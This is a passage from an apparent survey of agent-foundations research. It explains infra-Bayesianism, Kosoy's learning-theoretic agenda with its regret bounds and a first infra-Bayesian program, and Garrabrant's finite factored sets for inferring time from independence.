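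These answers meet the crude objection, but they rely heavily on the prior. An agent that had only the meteor hypothesis might well spend its time saying goodbye, if nothing else were still worth doing. Some hypotheses are also too loose to learn from. An agent can learn to bet well on a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, because past tosses are a guide to future ones, but not on a coin whose bias may be changed before every toss. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel had no general account of which hypotheses are tight enough to learn from, and Kosoy later tried to provide one in work on regret bounds.

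### Predictors and the Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, the content of box B depends on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel found a way to represent the predictor using ordinary environments and the maximin rule. They define one environment for each prediction the predictor might have made, and add a rule that if the agent ever deviates from the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward.

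With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor expected one box, B is full** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000, replaced by Nirvana |
| **Predictor expected both, B is empty** | $0, replaced by Nirvana | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the worst case is $0 for taking only box B and $1,000 for taking both boxes, so a maximin agent takes both. With Nirvana, a false prediction can never be the worst case. The worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking only box B and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only box B. Nirvana only removes the cases in which the predictor is wrong, and the agent never expects to reach it.

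The same method gives the answers that updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends in several harder problems. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the predictor expected the agent to pay on tails. An agent that chooses its policy before the toss will choose to pay on tails, since that policy earns $45 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent also pays after seeing tails, because the offset keeps the heads branch in its calculations. It also refuses to pay the honest researcher who writes about a possible scandal, the case in which evidential decision theory loses money.

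The trick works less well when a mistaken prediction would keep the agent from ever proving it wrong. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and gives it a lift only if he predicts that it will pay him once they reach the city. Suppose his predictions are 99% accurate, and that death is worth 0, survival after paying 0.4, and survival without paying 0.5. The policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

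This problem can be translated into separate environments with a Nirvana reward of N. In the environment where the driver has wrongly predicted refusal, an agent that intends to pay has only a 1% chance of reaching the city and proving him wrong, so its policy is worth 0.01N. If N is 100, that value is 1, so the worst case for paying is still 0.396 and the agent pays. If N is 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01, barely above the 0.005 for refusing. If the driver is perfect and N is finite, both policies have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to pay.

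If N is infinite, the method works in every case where the agent has some chance of exposing the mistake. For perfect predictors, Appel and Kosoy also had to allow probabilities that are infinitely small but not zero. They preferred a finite Nirvana, which gives a reward of 1 on every later step, because it simplified the mathematics and fitted better with learning theory, even though it covered fewer problems.

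Their most general version uses a belief function instead of Nirvana. The belief function assigns each policy a set of affine measures over everything that might happen under that policy. With a single policy-dependent environment, a maximin agent with the right belief function chooses exactly as UDT does. With several such environments, it chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. The problem of the $5 and the $10 also disappears, because the belief function gives a value to taking the $10 even if the agent is sure it won't.

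These results assume that the agent already has the right belief function. They show that the theory can express UDT's answers, but not that an agent could work them out from experience. The theory also doesn't explain what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, which functional decision theory requires. One critic took the theory's trouble with perfect predictors as a sign that it favors actions that do well across a range of possibilities, instead of identifying what logically makes a program succeed. The response was that this was partly true, but that an agent's beliefs must be of a kind it could learn.

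Many readers thought Nirvana looked like a hack. In April 2021 Appel published a better justification. He started from hypotheses that describe the whole world from outside, including the agent's behavior, and asked what each implies for an agent that follows a given policy. The most direct translation produced a state of maximal reward wherever a policy contradicted a hypothesis, so he did not have to add one.

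### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An infra-Bayesian agent usually still receives observations and sends out actions through a channel that its hypotheses assume without explaining. AIXI has the same feature. To describe the world physically, such an agent needs both a set of physical laws and a "bridge rule" specifying which part of the physical world produces its observations. The rule may be long and complicated, in which case a prior that favours simple hypotheses will penalize the physical hypothesis and may give more weight to a stranger one, such as the hypothesis that somebody is simulating the agent in order to manipulate it.

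Kosoy offered an alternative in November 2021 and explained it to Filan a few months later in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The proposal addresses naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world without giving one's own point of view a special place in it. A physicalist hypothesis is an infradistribution over both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent is uncertain about both, and the hypothesis specifies how they are related.

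An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a computation if its physical state depends on the computation's output. A calculator that shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 is computing the sum, because its display would be different if the sum were. A rock would be the same whatever the sum, so it isn't computing it. The agent locates itself in the world by checking whether the universe is running the agent's own source code, and on what inputs, so it needs no separate bridge rule. Its reward can depend directly on which computations are running, including those that make up other minds.

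However, this reward has to obey a severe restriction, the monotonicity principle, which requires that running an additional computation never lowers the reward. The restriction is needed because the bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a computation, but can never rule out that it is running others. If the agent wanted to prevent some computation, the worst case would include that computation whatever the agent did, so this preference could never affect its choices.

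Human values do not seem to work like that, since most people think that a life of unrelieved agony is worse than no life at all. If minds are computations, a physicalist agent can be indifferent to whether such a life occurs, but it cannot prefer that the life not occur. Kosoy recognized the conflict and left it as an open problem. The problem is serious for a theory meant to help align AI systems with human values, which include preventing suffering.

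## The learning-theoretic agenda, 2023–2026: from definitions to proved bounds and a first program

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of a larger programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which she first described in 2018. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) updates that description, partly because readers kept mistaking infra-Bayesianism for the whole programme. Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents in which one could prove that a particular AI design will pursue its user's goals under certain assumptions. Since 2023, she and Appel have proved bounds on how quickly an agent can learn hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and another group has written a small program that applies infra-Bayesian rules.

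### Why alignment would need theorems

Kosoy takes cryptography as her model. Engineers can use a proof that a protocol is secure to identify which assumptions to check, though the proof doesn't protect somebody who uses their birthday as a password. An informal argument that an AI system is safe may have many steps, any of which may hide an unnoticed assumption. Like Soares and Fallenstein, she thinks testing alone is not enough, but she adds that experiments combined with a theory can support predictions about larger systems and new algorithms. She also expects a theory to help even people who never calculate with it, much as understanding heat, work and temperature helps an engine designer think more clearly.

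People often ask her why a particular subproblem matters for alignment. Her general answer is that, for any aspect of intelligent agency we don't understand, an AI system without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and a system with it is probably misaligned. Alignment is a small target, and designers are likely to miss it when the system relies on a mechanism nobody can explain.

Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. Engineers have used many mechanisms safely before they could explain them, and whether an unexplained ability would give a system bad goals surely depends on the ability. Two readers who later reviewed the article disagreed about how useful the agenda would be once AI systems can do alignment research themselves. One thought the agenda was underrated because somebody has to decide what those systems should work on, while the other thought AIXI-style safety theory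 was overrated compared with plans that rely on automating research.

### Five things missing from AIXI

Kosoy organizes the theory around five problems with AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment.

AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Some learners provably approach the best possible behavior in a reasonable time, but only in environments far simpler than the real world. Many of them need time that grows with the number of possible states of the environment, and a room with 100 objects, each in one of ten states, has 10^100 possible states.

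AIXI also lacks guarantees for any particular world, because it is only optimal on average over its prior. Learning theorists usually want a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, rule out any such bound. If one of two levers leads permanently to a bad state, and nothing indicates which, no agent can learn the answer in time to use it. An environment can also be simple to describe and still take very long to learn. For example, an environment that gives no reward until the agent types a particular 20-bit password takes little more than 20 bits to describe, but the agent can only guess among about a million possibilities. The true environment may also not be among the agent's hypotheses, which is the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses.

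The other three problems are about goals and points of view. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, whereas a person can want fewer people to have malaria whether or not she ever hears about them. AIXI also looks for the simplest description of its own observations instead of the simplest physics, which led Kosoy to infra-Bayesian physicalism. Finally, AIXI defines an ideal agent but offers no way to tell whether a given person or program is an agent and what it wants.

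The last of these is awkward because any behavior maximizes some utility function, namely one that rewards exactly that behavior. To fix this, Kosoy proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It scores a policy by how well the policy pursues some goal given some prior, minus a penalty for how long the goal and the prior take to describe. The contrived goal takes as long to describe as the behavior, so it adds almost nothing to the policy's score.

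### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy also described how such a theory might lead to an aligned AI system. She called the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and later renamed it Computational Superimitation. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals, but much more effectively. In its simplest version, the protocol works as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents. The bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running, and ADAM determines which of those are agents.
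2. Identify the user. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything it outputs and whom it can see through a camera. No other agent would have such a short causal loop with the AI so early on.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user to evaluate it.

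A more elaborate version also infers each possible user's prior and looks for a bargain among the possible users. In both versions, the AI imitates only the user's past self, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The steps define what the AI should maximize but aren't an algorithm, and Kosoy expected that a practical system could only approximate them.

Her standard for alignment is that the AI approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. An AI that starts from those beliefs can still become much better informed than the user by seeing much more evidence, so it need not copy the user's mistakes.

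Kosoy outlined why she thought the protocol could be proved to meet this standard, but the outline relied on several unproved claims. ADAM has to recover a person's goals from the program the person is running. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal behavior is optimal for two utility functions, the two are equivalent in a certain local sense. She later added a note that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold. The inference also becomes exact only as the person's behavior approaches perfection, but nobody can improve on a perfect agent, so the AI needs some other advantage, such as faster computation.

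The protocol also relies on what Kosoy calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. She needs it because an AI might believe that it is in a simulation and act on that belief in ways its user would consider disastrous. Suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob. If each gives their own viewpoint a special place, Alice has more reason to think she is in a simulation than Bob has to think he is. But to simulate everything Alice sees, including Bob, the simulators would have to run Bob as well. If Bob is a physicalist, he will count that copy as himself, so he should take the possibility as seriously as Alice does.

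It is unclear whether people are physicalist agents in this sense. In 2023 one obstacle was the monotonicity principle, a restriction on a physicalist agent's rewards that human values seem to violate. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest problem with the framework, and added a note to the article saying she now had a "seemingly satisfactory solution". The user's prior also has to be close to the one the designers give the AI. Learning would remove a moderate difference between them in a world without traps, but if there are traps, the AI might make an irreversible mistake first.

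### Learning when nature has choices

The theorems that followed concern a much smaller problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round, the reward distribution can be any member of that set, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far.

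One of her examples is a small town with two intersections, where an algorithm sets the traffic lights each day to keep waiting times short. Two roads lead out of a residential neighborhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road are constant, but the algorithm isn't given either one. The split between beach and cinema trips may change from day to day with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis is a pair of averages, and it allows every distribution of traffic that has those averages.

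Ordinary bandit theory doesn't cover this case, because the distribution of traffic isn't fixed. The theory of adversarial bandits allows rewards to change arbitrarily between rounds, but when there are infinitely many arms, as there are here, it requires the reward to vary in a regular way from one arm to another. Drivers who suddenly switch from the beach to the cinema when a red light becomes too long would violate that requirement.

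Regret needs a new definition here. If H is the true hypothesis and E_H[r | x] is the lower expectation of the reward from arm x, the regret after N rounds is:

Regret = N × max over x of E_H[r | x] − min over nature's strategies of E[total reward]

Suppose the best arm guarantees an average of 0.4 per round, whatever nature does. Over 100 rounds, an agent that knew H could guarantee an expected total of 40. If a learner can guarantee only 35, its regret is 5. This standard is modest because it compares the learner with what an informed agent could guarantee, not with the best choices in hindsight.

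Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a set of hypotheses it has not ruled out. It picks the most optimistic one, meaning the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward, and pulls that arm repeatedly. Nature may use a different distribution each time, so a single outcome reveals little, but the average over many pulls must come close to what the true hypothesis allows. Once the average is informative enough, the algorithm discards hypotheses that do not fit it and starts again with the most optimistic one left.

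Optimism works because, as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, the chosen hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the true one. If the arm yields that much, the agent has no regret. If it yields less, the outcomes help eliminate the chosen hypothesis.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Kosoy proved that IUCB's regret grows no faster than:

R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C

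D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, and C is the range of possible rewards. R measures how large the hypotheses are in a suitable norm. In simple cases it is no larger than a condition number, the standard measure of how much a calculation can magnify errors. S is the sine of an angle. The average outcomes that a hypothesis allows form a flat slice through the set of all possible outcomes, and S is small if the slice only grazes the edge of that set. A tiny error in the hypothesis can then greatly change the worst case.

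Total regret grows with √N, the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. Regret grows at the same rate in ordinary bandits. If every hypothesis that would lead the agent to a bad arm also predicts clearly different outcomes there, regret grows only with the logarithm of N. Kosoy also proved that any bound expressed in these terms has to grow with D_Z, R and 1/S, but she did not know whether it had to depend on D_W.

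The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations, such as "the average number of trips is 0.6". An inequality such as "this coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time" does not qualify by itself. Kosoy made this restriction because some simple families of inequalities are very hard to learn. In one D-dimensional example, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). This lower bound is N^0.8 with 11 dimensions and N^0.98 with 101, which is close to the linear growth of an agent that learns nothing.

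### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) supplied much of the general account of learnable hypotheses that their theory lacked in 2020. It allowed any hypothesis that assigns a closed convex set of distributions to each action, including hypotheses defined by inequalities, and kept the same notion of regret. An action can also be a complete plan for a multi-step episode, so the theory covers some reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

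Their main tool was the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had devised for ordinary hypotheses, with one distribution per action. In one version, the coefficient for a set of hypotheses 𝓗 and a current estimate M̄ is:

dec_ε(𝓗, M̄) = min over p of max over M of { best reward under M − E_p[reward under M] }

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, and M ranges over the hypotheses in 𝓗 that are hard to tell apart from the estimate M̄ when the agent acts according to p, meaning that the squared Hellinger distance between their predictions averages at most ε². Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A good p should either earn nearly as much as possible or reveal which hypothesis is true.

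For instance, suppose a learner estimates that arm 1 pays $1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5. Under the only rival hypothesis, arm 2 pays with probability 0.9. Let ε be 0.1. If the learner pulls arm 2 less than about 9.5% of the time, it cannot easily distinguish the rival from its estimate, and it loses at least 27 cents a round if the rival is true. If it pulls arm 2 slightly more often, the rival no longer counts as hard to distinguish, so the only loss left to count is about one cent a round if arm 2 really is worse. The coefficient is therefore about 0.01.

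Appel and Kosoy had to change this definition in three ways to allow for sets of distributions. First, they made the distance asymmetric. A fair coin is at distance zero from the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, because the hypothesis allows fair coins. But the hypothesis is not at distance zero from the fair coin, because it also allows a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Second, they measured the agent's reward by the current estimate, since a hypothesis's worst-case reward may be lower than the reward nature actually gives. Third, they replaced the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, where a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance counts half as much, because with a sharp cutoff they could prove nothing about hypotheses just beyond it.

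The resulting algorithm estimates the model in each round and then chooses actions that minimize the coefficient. For ordinary hypotheses the estimates only have to be accurate, but for sets of distributions they must also avoid predicting too much reward. Averaging past outcomes can violate this second requirement indefinitely, so Appel and Kosoy's estimator imitates a prediction market instead. *Logical Induction* also relied on a market of traders, and Kosoy thinks the new results begin to unify the two theories.

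Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but together they determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as N raised to some power below 1. They also improved two earlier results. For the linear problems of Kosoy's thesis, regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. For reinforcement learning over T episodes in which nature can interfere, the dependence on T fell from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), which for a million episodes is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000.

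Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the average reward of an agent with low regret will approach or exceed the highest reward that any of them guarantees. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any efficient algorithm could achieve a similar rate for reinforcement learning.

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) is part of her search for what she calls a frugal compositional language, a way of describing complicated worlds that keeps good plans feasible to compute. While still working on the paper, she said it contained interesting preliminary results on a problem that was "still very much open".

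### The first program

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented what they described as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. An infradistribution normally has infinitely many members, but only its extreme points are needed to compute the worst-case value, just as a polygon's corners are enough to define it. The program therefore stores only these points, as a short list of affine measures. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners and the list does not grow. In each round the program computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, picks the policy with the highest value, acts and updates.

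As a check, they gave the program a single affine measure, so it had no alternatives over which to take a worst case. It then behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner in four two-armed bandit problems.

Aryal and colleagues next tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two arms whose chances of paying may change before every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, arm 1's chance is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4, and the agent loses 0.3 a round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain of those same two chances always pulls arm 1, and loses 0.5 a round if the chances are actually 0.3 and 0.8. Neither agent learns anything in this test. The comparison does little to show an advantage, because the Bayesian agents were certain of one particular pair of chances.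 As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2.

Their version of Newcomb's problem replaces the $1,000,000 and the $1,000 with $10 and $1. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which is α if the agent always takes one box and 1 − α if it never does. The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is:

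10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

If α is above 11/20 = 0.55, the reward rises with p, so the agent should always take one box. Below that threshold it should always take both, and at the threshold every policy earns an average of $5.50. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1.

The program chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. But the designers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. The calculation also contains no worst case. Evidential decision theory, too, recommends taking one box from an accurate predictor. The test confirms that the program can represent a predictor correctly, but leaves open the harder question of whether such an agent could discover that it faces one.

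The most informative experiment was a bandit with a trap. One arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but doesn't assign any probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do, and in one case that probability is badly wrong.

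| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the misinformed Bayesian pulled it about 64 times. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of its 100 rounds, so it got almost no evidence that the better arm was safe.

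With the same figures, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 minus ten times the probability that the world is risky. A Bayesian who gives a risky world more than a 4% chance would therefore avoid the trap too. With infra-Bayesianism, the designers did not have to choose that probability, but in mostly safe worlds its caution cost about 40 cents a round.

Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret remains linear, meaning that it keeps losing a constant amount per round. This doesn't contradict the √N theorems, because in the trap experiment they compare the agent with one that knows the true world, a much stricter standard than the best guarantee. Their program also picks the policy with the best current worst-case value, without the deliberate exploration that the proofs rely on.

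### How far this is from the protocol

Kosoy's bandit theorems and her work with Appel mainly address part of one of her five problems, learning when no hypothesis describes the whole world. They avoid traps because every round or episode starts afresh, and they ignore how much computation learning takes. The 2026 program does none of the things Physicalist Superimitation would need an agent to do: act in a world with irreversible mistakes, reason about which computations the universe is running, recognize a person among them, and infer what that person wants.

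In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as still informal and planned to develop it in stages. The first was a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions. The second was a version that people could build in some utopian scenario, for example if all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years to work on it. Only then would she try to make it practical. She planned to leave most of this work until the underlying theory was much further along.

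Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and disagreed with Soares's view that adding researchers to an alignment programme rarely helps. Several newcomers have since taken on separate parts of the agenda. Hanna Gabor, for example, worked on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents, and Ali Cataltepe worked on how to account for computation time. In a later review of her article, Kosoy wrote that she still had more problems ready to work on than competent people to work on them. She had a reason to say this because she was trying to recruit researchers, but the theorems of 2024 and 2025 suggest that a small amount of sustained work can produce progress on at least the learning problem.

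## Finite factored sets, 2021 onwards: inferring time from independence

Scott Garrabrant developed finite factored sets at MIRI and published the theory in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). This research moved outside MIRI only in June 2024, when Garrabrant's team left. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a way of writing it as a product of factors. Garrabrant used this structure to infer, from probabilities alone, which of two things comes first.

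Garrabrant's previous project, Cartesian frames (2020), describes a situation as a table. Each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. If the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the environment settles whether it rains, the table has four worlds. He also wanted to derive time from these tables, but concluded that they mostly failed to capture it. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame with neither factor marked as the agent. A third factor makes it possible to describe an agent that contains a smaller one.

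### What Pearl's method takes for granted

A correlation between two things doesn't show which caused the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl found that patterns of independence among three or more variables can sometimes show this. For example, burglaries and earthquakes both set off a house alarm. Each is correlated with the alarm, but they are independent of each other. The alarm can't cause them, because then they would be correlated, so it must come after them.

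Pearl represents such conclusions as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A rule called d-separation determines from the graph which variables are independent given the values of certain others.

Garrabrant objected that Pearl's method of inferring causes from observations alone requires someone to supply the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom will reason from the wrong variables, however good her statistics are. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and to consider every variable that could be defined on them. But many of those variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's method works poorly with such variables.

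### Factors, histories and time

A partition of a set of worlds divides it into non-empty parts that don't overlap. It can be read as a question, with one part for each answer. For example, if the worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the question "What is the first bit?" divides them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. Four worlds have 15 partitions, and Garrabrant treats each as a variable.

A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one world. The first bit and the second bit form a factorization. So do the first bit and the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The other two are the second bit with the XOR, and a trivial factorization whose single factor puts each world in its own part.

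A set of six worlds has 61 factorizations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised that a standard online encyclopedia of about 300,000 integer sequences did not include the sequence of these counts, and he added it in April 2021.

Three definitions do most of the work:

- The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out X.
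- X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if h(Y) contains every factor in h(X), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains at least one more.

The order in time therefore depends on the factorization:

| Factors | History of first bit | History of second bit | History of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First bit and second bit** | First bit | Second bit | Both factors |
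| **First bit and XOR** | First bit | Both factors | XOR |

With the factors in the top row, the XOR comes last. With those in the bottom row, the second bit does.

One can think of the factors as independent sources of randomness. If their values become known one at a time, whatever the order, a variable that is "before" another is always settled no later than the other. This differs from clock time. A year's average temperature counts as no later than the daily temperatures, because they determine it, even if nobody calculates it until the following January.

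### The fundamental theorem

Nobody can observe a factorization directly, but probabilities are easier to estimate. Garrabrant connected the two with his fundamental theorem of finite factored sets.

The theorem also covers the case where the value of a third variable Z is known. Given that Z = z, the history of X is the smallest set of factors that determines X in all the worlds where Z = z and has no link to the other factors once Z = z is known. For example, if the factors are two coins, learning that they match links them, so the history of the first coin grows to include both coins. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value z, their histories share no factor.

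Now consider all the probability distributions in which the factors are independent of one another. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every such distribution P and all values x, y and z:

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

This is the usual definition of conditional independence, written without division so that it still makes sense when z has probability zero.

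The theorem needs the word "every" because independence can hold by coincidence for particular probabilities, whereas orthogonality describes the underlying structure. If both coins are fair, the first coin is independent of the XOR, although the XOR depends on both coins. If the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the first coin and the XOR are no longer independent.

To prove this, Garrabrant wrote the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If the histories are disjoint, both sides of the equation break up into the same pieces. The converse is harder. If the two sides are equal for every distribution, they must be the same polynomial, and polynomials, like whole numbers, split into irreducible pieces in only one way. If the histories of X and Y shared a factor, the piece of P(z) containing that factor would have to divide either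 every P(x and z) or every P(y and z). In the first case X would not depend on the factor, and in the second Y would not, so they could not share it.

### Two bits and an order in time

Garrabrant's first example uses the four worlds above. To put numbers to it, suppose that a very long series of trials produces these frequencies, and that nobody knows what the bits mean:

| World | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
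|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The first bit is 1 with probability 0.30 and the XOR is 1 with probability 0.20. Both are 1 only in world 10, which has probability 0.06 = 0.30 × 0.20, so the first bit and the XOR are independent. The second bit is correlated with each of them.

If we take this independence as a sign of orthogonality, an order in time follows:

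1. The second bit and the XOR together determine the first bit. So every factor in the history of the first bit is in the history of the second bit or of the XOR.
2. The first bit and the XOR are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in the history of the XOR. They must all be in the history of the second bit, which makes the first bit before the second.
3. The first bit and the second bit also determine the XOR. By the same reasoning, the second bit's history contains the whole history of the XOR.
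4. The XOR is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the second bit's history but not in the first bit's, so the first bit is strictly before the second.

This holds for every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors, because Garrabrant lets several elements of the underlying set correspond to the same observed world. A natural explanation of the numbers is a noisy line that flips the first bit 20% of the time. The second bit is what arrives, and the XOR records whether the line flipped it.

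Given only the two bits, Pearl's method cannot determine which way the arrow between them points, because an arrow in either direction can account for any pair of correlated variables. It could determine the direction if it were also given the XOR as a third variable, since the second bit would then be a common effect of the first bit and the XOR, like the burglar alarm. Garrabrant's method considers every partition, so it includes the XOR without being given it.

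In a second example, Garrabrant added a third bit that is correlated with the first bit and the XOR, but independent of each once the second bit is known. He proved that the first bit must then come before the second, and the second before the third.

### Good concepts and deterministic functions

The example is also about which concepts are basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented color words such as "grue" to show that some concepts are better for reasoning than others. In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and "grue" means a green 0 or a blue 1. If number and color are independent, then number corresponds to the first bit, color to the XOR, and grueness to the second bit. Grueness is then inferred to be later than the other two, and therefore derived from them. If number had been independent of grueness instead, color would have been the derived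 concept.

Garrabrant suggested a use for this in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. People who study neural networks often look for concepts in individual neurons, but the neurons may be as poor a starting point as grue. A theory of which variables are basic might help researchers find a better one. He called this a proof of concept and did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly.

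The theory also handles a kind of relationship that defeats causal graphs. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, explain the problem with a large set of quantities, their average, and a noisy measurement of the average. Think of the energies of all the particles in a gas, the gas's temperature, and the reading of an imprecise thermometer. Two independence facts hold:

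- Once one knows the temperature, the particles' energies reveal nothing more about the reading.
- Once one knows the energies, the temperature reveals nothing more about the reading, because the energies already determine it.

Under the rules of d-separation, these two facts would make the reading independent of both the energies and the temperature, which is false. So no graph can represent all the independences correctly. The obvious graph, with arrows from energies to temperature to reading, leaves out the second fact. In a factored set, the temperature is constant once the energies are known. Its history is then empty, so it is orthogonal to the reading, as the second fact requires.

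### What it was meant to do for theories of agency

Garrabrant was mainly motivated by a loop in the usual picture of an agent. A chess player chooses her move because of the reply she expects, and the move then influences the reply. Treating the expected and actual replies as one variable puts that variable both before and after the move. Garrabrant told Filan that he had spent years on loops like this. He proposed treating the forecast as a coarser description of what happens, such as "my opponent takes the bishop" instead of the full position. A coarser partition is never later than a finer one, so the forecast can come before the move and the full outcome after it.

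Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, and then they aren't functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but thought exact relationships were still useful in a simplified model, where two calculators always agree even though real ones might not. Such a model leaves out agents with poor forecasts, and an agent smaller than its world will make many poor forecasts.

The 2021 paper also defines observation. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that the event doesn't happen, orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if the event were certain.

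Two Newcomb-like problems fail this test. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see the million dollars, but its choice affects whether the money is there, so the first condition fails. In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent would pay after tails affects what it receives after heads, so the second condition fails. In both problems, updateless decision theory also advises the agent not to treat what it has seen as settled. Garrabrant's definition gives a formal reason why this advice can be right in these problems and unnecessary in most everyday cases.

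Factored sets also provide a limited account of counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different. One can change the values of some factors in a world and keep the rest the same. On the noisy line, this determines what would have arrived if the sender had sent a 1 and the noise had been the same. But it doesn't determine what else would have been different if a 1 had arrived, since either the message or the noise could have changed. Garrabrant thought this explained why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't.

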